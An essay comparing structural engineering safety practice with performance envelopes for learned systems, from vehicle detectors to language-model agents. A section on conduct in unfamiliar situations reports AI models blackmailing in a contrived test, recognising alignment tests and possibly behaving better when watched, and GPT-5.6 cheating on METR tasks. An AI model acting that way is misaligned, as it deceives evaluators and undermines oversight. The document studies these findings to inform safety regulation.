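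A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company used it for a task in the second group, running it again wouldn't help.

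Task length sometimes predicts failure too weakly to support a time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark where b is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. When b is 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. A similar minimum would make sense for any novelty measure in an envelope, since a distance that barely predicts error is no basis for setting different limits at different levels.

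METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's curve are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from general capability scores, which adds error to these ratios, but that error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

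Like the reliability index, the score does not measure how severe a failure is. An agent that stops and asks for help fails the task just as one that deletes the customer's files does. A safety requirement needs a separate limit, probably a far lower one, on the second kind of failure, which a time horizon cannot express.

### Conduct in unfamiliar situations

An agent capable of a task can still cheat, deceive its user or cause damage while doing it. Developers use alignment training to teach models to behave well, but they can't include every situation an agent will meet. The performance curve for conduct would show how often an agent misbehaves at each distance from the situations in that training.

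In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of alignment training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. It also helped to train on stories of AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

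This is the strongest argument for measuring conduct at more than one distance from the training cases. A developer who tested only near them would have approved the first kind of training, which did little elsewhere. The result for the second kind is encouraging, but "about zero" on one test doesn't establish a very low rate unless the test had a very large number of trials.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a less hopeful general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found training that failed to carry over. A regulator should start from Lindsey's view and assume that good conduct near the training cases is weak evidence of good conduct far from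 them until a developer shows otherwise.

Distance is even harder to define for conduct than for skill. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including a tendency to blackmail in one highly contrived scenario. Gemini acquires many of its traits when it learns to imitate example answers written by another model, the teacher. For some small sets of questions, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed the blackmail, but deleting the same questions and answers did not.

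Nobody yet knows which features of the remaining examples carried the trait. One hypothesis is that a model can pick up a teacher's traits from examples on unrelated subjects. If so, a measure based on text similarity would miss the cause, because the examples that make a model blackmail someone need not resemble blackmail.

Tests of conduct are harder to rely on if a model can recognise them. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. Such a model might behave better in a situation that looks like a test than in one that doesn't, even if both are equally far from its training data. Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic found in September 2026 that models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A requirement for conduct would need tests that vary how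 realistic a situation looks separately from how novel it is.

### Margins below a capability threshold

Several developers have built a safety margin into their policies for the most capable models. In these policies, they define capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Because developers can't test a model continuously, some also set a warning level below the threshold. The gap between the two is often called a safety buffer.

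Early versions tied the buffer to how often developers would test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for gains in efficiency, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of later improvement, with warning levels low enough to cover the gap between tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests after every twofold increase.

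None of these companies derived the multiple in its policy from a tolerated probability of crossing a threshold unnoticed. Companies training similar models at the same time chose multiples that differed by a factor of three, so at most one multiple could have matched a common level of risk.

Anthropic and Google also abandoned their original numbers. Anthropic lengthened its time interval to six months in October 2024. Google's February 2025 revision dropped the sixfold rule but kept the warning level, now called an alert threshold, and allowed for adjusting it if progress made the buffer inadequate. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, which is how such a margin should work. OpenAI still applied its capability thresholds in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6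 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

A buffer of this kind mainly covers growth in capability between tests, so its size should depend on how fast models improve. If the threshold were a time horizon and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a model's successors could have horizons 1.8 times as long after three months and 3.2 times as long after six. A structural safety factor instead covers uncertainty about a finished building and about loads that engineers mostly assume to be stable.

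Measurement error needs its own allowance, and for the newest models the error can be far larger than the growth. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and, after discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. This test alone could therefore rule out that the model had crossed a threshold only if the threshold were at least 11,400 hours, 160 times the estimate. METR didn't consider the estimate robust, and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

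Many thresholds have no units in which to calculate a margin. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "High" capability in self-improvement as having an effect equal to giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. An engineer can divide a beam's strength by the load on it because both are forces, but there is no equivalent way to calculate how far a model falls below that description.

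Structural codes also put separate factors on load and strength, whereas a capability buffer applies only to the load. A model's capability resembles the load because a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it misbehaves, and its safeguards resemble the strength. A developer can use the buffer to decide when to strengthen the safeguards, but even a large buffer provides no margin if the new safeguards are weaker than the developer believes.

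## Which parts of structural practice carry over

Structural engineers define failure precisely, measure it at several levels of demand, and sometimes limit it at more than one level. These habits carry over fairly well to learned systems. Their probability calculations and reliance on past designs mostly don't, because these depend on measured distributions and long records that learned systems lack. Redundancy and inspection carry over only in an altered form.

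### The eight cases compared

| Case | Horizontal axis | What counts as failure | Who sets the limit | Source of exposure estimate | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load and resistance factors | None (all loads over 50 years together) | A part passes its strength limit | Standards committees | Records of wind, snow and other loads | Single number for each combination of loads |
| Earthquake rules | Strength of shaking | A component reaches its limit state, or a building collapses | Standards committees | Hazard curve for the site | Points on a curve (two for nuclear plants, one for buildings) and a yearly total |
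| Image recognition | Visual change from the original photograph | A wrong or changed label | Researchers, from experiments on people | None | Single number up to a boundary |
| Chemical models | Distance from the training molecules | An unreliable prediction | Developers, subject to regulators' judgement | None, since regulators judge one substance at a time | Boundary |
| Runtime monitors | Distance of recent inputs from the training data | Too many wrong predictions in a batch | Developers | Inputs met in use | Boundary, sometimes with a fitted curve |
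| Mathematical guarantees | Size of the shift in a whole population | Average error above a chosen level | Whoever uses the guarantee | An assumed maximum shift | Curve |
| Aviation | None (one fixed domain) | The system fails to warn or act | Regulators | Developer's estimate of operating conditions | Single number inside a boundary |
| Language models | Task length, or a substitute for novelty | An unfinished task | Nobody for tasks, developers for dangerous capabilities | Unknown to outsiders | Curve without a limit |

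Researchers have plotted performance curves in five of the six learned-system cases (aviation is the exception), but no regulator enforces a graded limit in any of them. Only the earthquake rules combine a measured axis, limits at stated levels and an estimate of exposure. Those limits also exist before anyone designs a particular building, whereas developers of chemical models and runtime monitors often draw a boundary after seeing where the errors are.

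Seismologists can estimate the earthquake hazard at a site without knowing the building, because the ground shakes in much the same way whatever stands there. Novelty, however, depends on the training data, so each detector needs its own exposure estimate. The same foggy street can be common in one detector's training data and rare in another's. Visual change and task length avoid this problem only because they don't measure novelty.

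### Limit states and fragility curves

Limit states work for structures because engineers can write failure as an equation. Jeon and colleagues list excessive stress, displacement and loss of load-carrying capacity among the conditions a limit state can represent. For a learned system, the condition must describe harm, not just a wrong output. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives an example safety requirement for an automated vehicle getting into the right lane for a turn. The vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Limit states therefore carry over wherever engineers can state the harm in measurable terms like these, as they can for braking and steering but not for much of what language models do.

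A fragility curve also works only if stronger shaking is generally worse and engineers know the curve's approximate shape. Learned systems don't reliably meet either condition, as shown by the models that did better under strong glass blur than under mild blur.

Fitting a standard curve can also go wrong when failures are scarce. Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves* that the usual fit breaks down if no test produces a failure, or if every failure occurs at stronger shaking than every survival. The fitted curve can then become a vertical step. A good detector produces this kind of data on familiar inputs, where testers may see no mistakes. Raw error rates in bands avoid this problem too.

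Measuring such curves is practical. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added artificial fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 street photographs and ran three vehicle detectors on them. A detector passed a weather setting if its F1 score, which here combines missed vehicles and false detections, was at least 0.65. Their method, ALONSO, chooses each test based on how much it should reduce uncertainty about the remaining settings. It accurately located the boundary between passing and failing after testing about 69 of 729 combinations. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues choose earthquake signals for tests similarly.

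The same experiment shows that curves don't transfer between detectors. Using one detector's boundary to predict another's results raised the share of wrong pass-or-fail decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%. In medium fog and the deepest darkness, the detector with the highest score in clear conditions was the only one of the three to fail. Nuclear engineers can assume a generic spread when they have only one point on a plant's fragility curve. Certifiers have no comparable shortcut for detectors, so they can still use fragility curves but need to measure one for each model instead of relying on the standard formula.

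### Testing a novelty measure

*Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions* (Luco and Cornell, 2007) applies two tests, efficiency and sufficiency, to measures of shaking. Both tests also suit measures of novelty. An efficient novelty measure separates errors from correct answers well. If the measure is sufficient, then once its value is known, nothing else about the input, such as the kind of shift, helps to predict the error.

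Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, provide data for both tests, although they don't use these terms. They trained a model to tell code with a security flaw from its repaired version, then sorted the test examples into ten equal groups by distance from the nearest training example. Accuracy fell from 83% in the nearest group to 48%, about chance, in the farthest.

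That slope is useful for setting limits on groups. For single examples the measure was weak, scoring only 0.593 at separating errors from correct answers (0.5 is chance). Groups at nearly the same distance could also differ in accuracy. Code that writes outside its allotted memory had an average distance of 0.55, and the model classified it with 72% accuracy. Code that uses memory after releasing it had an average distance of 0.57, but accuracy was only 54%. With more than 230 examples of each, that difference is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also stress that results were worse on code from unfamiliar projects than on code with more recent flaws, even though the latter was more distant. That gap was only six points, small enough to be chance.

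Distance can even fail to predict whether a shift does any harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Far from its training data, such a model gives the same answer for every input, so its accuracy is how often that answer is right. On income data, always answering "low income" was more accurate for women than the model's usual predictions, but the constant answer on forest data was usually wrong.

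Earthquake engineers haven't solved this problem either. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues write that current measures of shaking don't meet the sufficiency assumption, especially for structures with complicated responses. Engineers can still use a fragility curve if the test signals match the earthquakes expected at the site. The equivalent for a learned system is to apply each limit separately to darkness, fog, unfamiliar places and any other kind of shift that matters. An envelope can then work with an insufficient novelty measure, but only for the kinds of shift that testers included.

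### Limits at two levels

The two-point rule for nuclear components works partly because the assumed fragility curve has only two parameters, so two limits constrain the whole curve. A learned system's error curve could meet the limits at both novelty levels and still rise between them. Also, "1.5 times the design earthquake" has a physical meaning, but an input with a novelty score of 0.6 isn't twice as novel as one with a score of 0.3.

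Fog is an exception. In the ALONSO tests, doubling the fog setting doubles the rate at which light fades with distance, and the strongest setting corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that detection varies systematically with fog density. A regulator could therefore set one limit at 100 metres of visibility and another at 50. But this scale covers only one hazard and, like visual change, doesn't depend on the training data.

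The structural practice of setting limits at two levels is still worth using for novelty, with each level checked separately. A regulator should define each level by the inputs it contains. For example, one level could contain every input beyond the distance that 99% of familiar inputs stay within. The regulator should test inputs from throughout each level, not just at its edge.

### Separate factors and safety reserves

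Load and resistance factors work because load and strength have the same units and their uncertainties come from different sources. Separate factors carry over to performance envelopes as long as the system's behaviour doesn't change the inputs it receives. A learned system has no strength to divide by a load, but testers separately estimate how often inputs at each novelty level occur and how often the system fails on them, so each estimate can have its own margin. If far inputs make up an estimated 0.1% of use, a cautious engineer might plan for 0.2%, while the confidence bound provides the margin on the error rate.

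An older proposal adapts the safety factor more directly. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, describes safety reserves, which compare a model with the best one possible. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, such as the mix of weather in use. R(h, θ) is the average loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest loss any model could achieve if θ were known. The reserve limits

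**the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)**

or the largest difference between the two. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 12% in fog, while the best possible detector would miss 1% and 10%. The ratio is worse in clear weather (2, compared with 1.2), but the difference is worse in fog (2 points, compared with 1). An engineer who improves the ratio and one who improves the difference would therefore work on different conditions.

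A reserve of this kind also doesn't limit harm. A detector could match the best possible one in fog and still miss one pedestrian in ten, whereas a structural safety factor above 1 means the structure should stand. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for most real tasks, either. Varshney's reserves are more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether to approve one.

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) includes a constraint that is closer to an envelope. It limits the risk of harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Like an envelope, it prevents good results on common cases from hiding bad ones on a smaller group.

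### The reliability index and calibration

The reliability index β carries over as a unit, but not as a way to calculate how safe a system is. The calculation assumes that strength varies randomly from one beam to the next and that engineers have measured the variation. Copies of a neural network are identical, and their failures, like those of other software, are systematic. For most learned systems, nearly all the randomness comes from the inputs. An engineer can still restate a measured error rate as a β, which helps in comparing models before and after a shift, but the conversion adds no evidence.

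Calibration depends on a record of designs that people already accept as safe enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation, nuclear power and similar industries developed their methods over decades of operation, accidents and changes in regulation. Learned systems have no such record at stated levels of novelty, and the differences between detectors in the ALONSO tests suggest that one system's record would be of little use for another.

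A record of past success can mislead even when it concerns almost the same equipment. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited a subsystem's success in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed.

Human performance is the best available substitute for calibration data from systems in use. Regulators already use it as a single standard for driving, and experiments like those on distorted photographs could supply a human error rate at each level of novelty. Proper calibration will have to wait until regulators have collected error rates at each level from systems in use, so there is good reason to start recording them now.

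### Redundancy and identical copies

One serious objection is that redundancy depends on parts failing separately. A bad weld weakens one building, but a flaw in a network is present in every car that runs it. If a thousand buildings each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, an engineer would expect about one failure, and ten would be extraordinary. If a thousand identical cars all fail in the same condition, and that condition has a 0.1% chance of occurring, the likely result is no failures, but all the cars could fail at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. Earthquakes also strike many buildings at once, but the buildings differ in strength. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to one security tool that stopped a large share of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets.

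Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially if the models share algorithms, training data or a foundation model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations overstate the problem, because forecasting errors can be correlated without any shared defect. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated because each error would depend only on what happened.

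Evidence from software is cleaner. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used several vendors' models and three programming languages, and ran every version on the same million test cases. The average version failed on 387 cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

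A majority vote over every group of three versions reduced the average to 131 failures. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. The vote never failed in 11,844 of the 17,296 groups, but the remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, more than a single version. The vote failed when two of the three versions shared a bug. These were ordinary programs, not learned systems, but many of the shared bugs came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. For a learned system the training data is the specification, so a gap in widely used data could also cause different systems to share failures.

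The best reply is to stop assuming that models fail independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) focuses on the probability that all the models fail together rather than on each model's own error rate. Testers can measure that probability directly on far inputs, where the envelope's limit is loose. Redundancy carries over if engineers drop the independence assumption, and a different kind of sensor is probably a better second check than another camera network. Redundancy doesn't protect a fleet from a flaw that every car shares, but a manufacturer can limit that risk by releasing new versions to a few cars first and keeping the old version ready.

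### Inspection and retraining

Building inspectors look for visible faults, such as cracks, corrosion and missing bolts. A network's weights don't deteriorate, and nobody can tell by looking at them that the network never learned to recognize a wheelchair. An inspector can instead check how the system performs on recent inputs.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's domain into situations by weather and light, keep a separate success rate and uncertainty for each, and update these as new results arrive. A person detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in their test images overall, but only five of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Missing those five as well would have lowered the overall figure by 0.02 percentage points. With so few cases, the true rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%, and their method reports this uncertainty separately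 from the overall average.

Measuring the success rate in each situation depends on assigning each case to the right situation. If a monitor mistakenly counted 22 clear daytime cases as foggy, the apparent success rate in fog would rise from 23% to about 44%. An envelope has the same weakness if its novelty measure puts familiar inputs in the far level.

Inspection is harder when the system keeps changing. A building rarely changes much after completion, but a developer may retrain a model every few weeks. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, model parameters or how a system fits together can have very large effects. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), a drone detector trained only on clear images found far fewer drones as fog thickened, while one trained on a mixture declined gradually. Retraining can change the shape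 of the curve as well as the distances.

Testers can still reuse their labelled images, because a photograph of a pedestrian keeps the same label whichever model is tested. They need to recalculate the distances and run the test again. They also need to keep the images secret and replace some regularly, or developers will tune their models to them. Calculating distances with a separate network that nobody retrains also helps, because an image's distance then changes only when the training data does. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that such a network separated unfamiliar code from familiar code about as well as the versions they had trained further (0.739 compared with 0.735).

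### Users and attackers

Unlike the wind acting on a building, people respond to the design of the car they use. Kroll and colleagues note that people who supervise automation become complacent and lose track of the situation. When an Uber test car hit and killed a person with a bicycle in 2018, the system had failed to recognize the victim, and the safety driver wasn't in a position to compensate. A better detector could make drivers less attentive, so its remaining mistakes would be more dangerous. The exposure distribution can also change if people start using the system on roads they previously avoided. Continued measurement can reveal this change in exposure, but the detector's error rate alone can't show whether drivers have become less attentive.

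Attackers are worse because they choose their inputs. If a detector fails on 1% of the images at some level of novelty, an attacker who finds those images can make it fail every time. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that exploitable flaws can pass from a large model to smaller ones trained to imitate it, so one attack may work on many products. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* distinguishes safety (protecting the world from the system) from security (protecting the system from the world). A performance envelope is a safety requirement, so deliberate attacks need a separate one. Guarantees that hold for every small change to an image are a better basis for that requirement than any average.

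### Rare events with a heavy tail

Exposure is hard to estimate when the distribution of events has a heavy tail, because unrecorded events may matter more than recorded ones. For example, a car will extremely rarely meet a sofa on the motorway, a runaway horse or someone in a dinosaur costume, but there are so many such possibilities that meeting at least one of them is not extremely rare.

A standard estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough size for the gap. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 unusual events and 500 kinds occurred only once, the chance is about 0.5%. More driving reduces this chance slowly. If the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k², collecting 100 times as much data makes a new kind only ten times less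 likely.

The distribution of strong earthquakes also has a heavy tail, since the usual hazard formula is a power law. But a rare earthquake is mostly a stronger version of a common one, so engineers can calculate how a building would respond. Rare inputs to a learned system can differ in kind from common ones, as a dinosaur costume differs from a raincoat, so this kind of calculation doesn't carry over to them.

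An envelope can account for these events without anyone listing them, by counting every input beyond its last level as a failure and limiting how often such inputs occur. This works for moderate targets if the novelty measure rates strange inputs as highly novel. For the strictest targets the objection stands, because showing that such events are rare enough would take too much driving. The National Academies list as an open question whether engineers can bound in advance how large a shift a system will encounter.

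### Safe components in unsafe systems

Kroll and colleagues make the broadest objection, which is that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because harm can arise from how components, people and organizations interact. They class benchmark scores and robustness to altered inputs as component properties, which are necessary for safety but not sufficient. A performance envelope is also a component property. Suppose a detector meets every limit in its envelope, but the braking software waits a second before acting to avoid false alarms. The car could still hit a pedestrian it had detected in time.

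Precise numbers might even make matters worse. The paper warns that organizations often accept a manufacturer's low failure probability without question and gain a false sense of control. An envelope contains more numbers than a single error rate, so it could seem more authoritative than it is.

Structural engineers would accept most of this, since they too rely on checking and inspection to catch the human errors that the reliability index leaves out. It is sensible to derive the envelope from an analysis of the whole system, as in the aircraft braking example, and also to test the assembled system. An outside body should run the tests and report the results to someone with the power to withdraw the system. These measures address the objection that an envelope is useless, but companies may still treat it as enough.

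### A sample clause for a pedestrian detector

The following clause is for a car that brakes automatically. An encounter means one pedestrian in the car's path, however many images the camera takes. The numerical limits are illustrative.

| Entry | Wording | Can current evidence fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The detector does not report the pedestrian while the car can still stop. | Yes |
| Novelty measure | The distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training image, calculated with a network that the regulator chooses and nobody retrains. An encounter takes the score of its most distant image. | Partly. Testers can calculate it, but it may not be sufficient. |
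| Levels | Level 1 extends to the distance that 99% of held-out familiar encounters stay within. Level 2 extends from there to a stated limit, D. | Yes |
| Limits | The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 encounters at level 1 and 1 in 100 at level 2. The second limit applies separately to darkness, rain, fog and unfamiliar places. | No. There is no accepted record to calibrate against. |
| Confidence | The 95% upper bound on each miss rate is within its limit, using independent encounters. | Yes |
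| Exposure | At most 1% of encounters are at level 2 and 1 in 20,000 beyond D, both with 95% confidence, in randomly chosen recordings from the intended roads. | Partly. Manufacturers can collect the recordings, but rare events remain uncertain. |
| Total | The detector misses at most 1 in 4,000 encounters, counting all those beyond D as misses. | Partly. The sum is simple, but depends on the exposure estimate. |
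| Beyond D | The car slows to a speed at which its other sensors are enough to avoid a collision. It does not rely on the driver to take over. | Partly. Monitors miss some novel inputs and raise many false alarms. |
| Retest | The manufacturer repeats the tests after any change to the model, training data or camera, before use in a new region, and whenever monthly samples exceed an exposure or error limit. | Yes, though nobody knows how small a change is safe to ignore. |

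The total of 0.00025 misses per encounter follows from the other entries. Level 1 contributes at most 0.0001, level 2 contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and encounters beyond D contribute 0.00005. If the system missed nothing, the tests would need about 30,000 encounters at level 1 and 299 for each of the four kinds of shift at level 2. Showing that encounters beyond D are rare enough would take about 60,000 more encounters from ordinary driving, none of them beyond D.

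Existing datasets are a poor source for the exposure entry. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that the rain labels in nuScenes, a driving dataset, don't record how hard it was raining or separate falling rain from a wet road. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Reviewers would also have to find the pedestrians without using the detector's output, since that output leaves out the people the detector missed.

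The fallback has to be automatic because there is too little time for human review. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that such review suits decisions that allow time for it. When a system has only milliseconds to act, the only options are those that stop operations in a reasonable way, like the dead man's switch on a train. A car has slightly longer, but a sudden stop in traffic is dangerous, so the clause calls for slowing down.

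Predicting the results in a new region can help a manufacturer decide where to test first, but it can't replace the retest. ALONSO made similar predictions for new scenes on roads it already covered. From a clear image alone, it correctly predicted in 78% of weather settings whether a detector would meet the requirement. Four tests on the new scene raised this to 82%, which still left nearly one prediction in five wrong.
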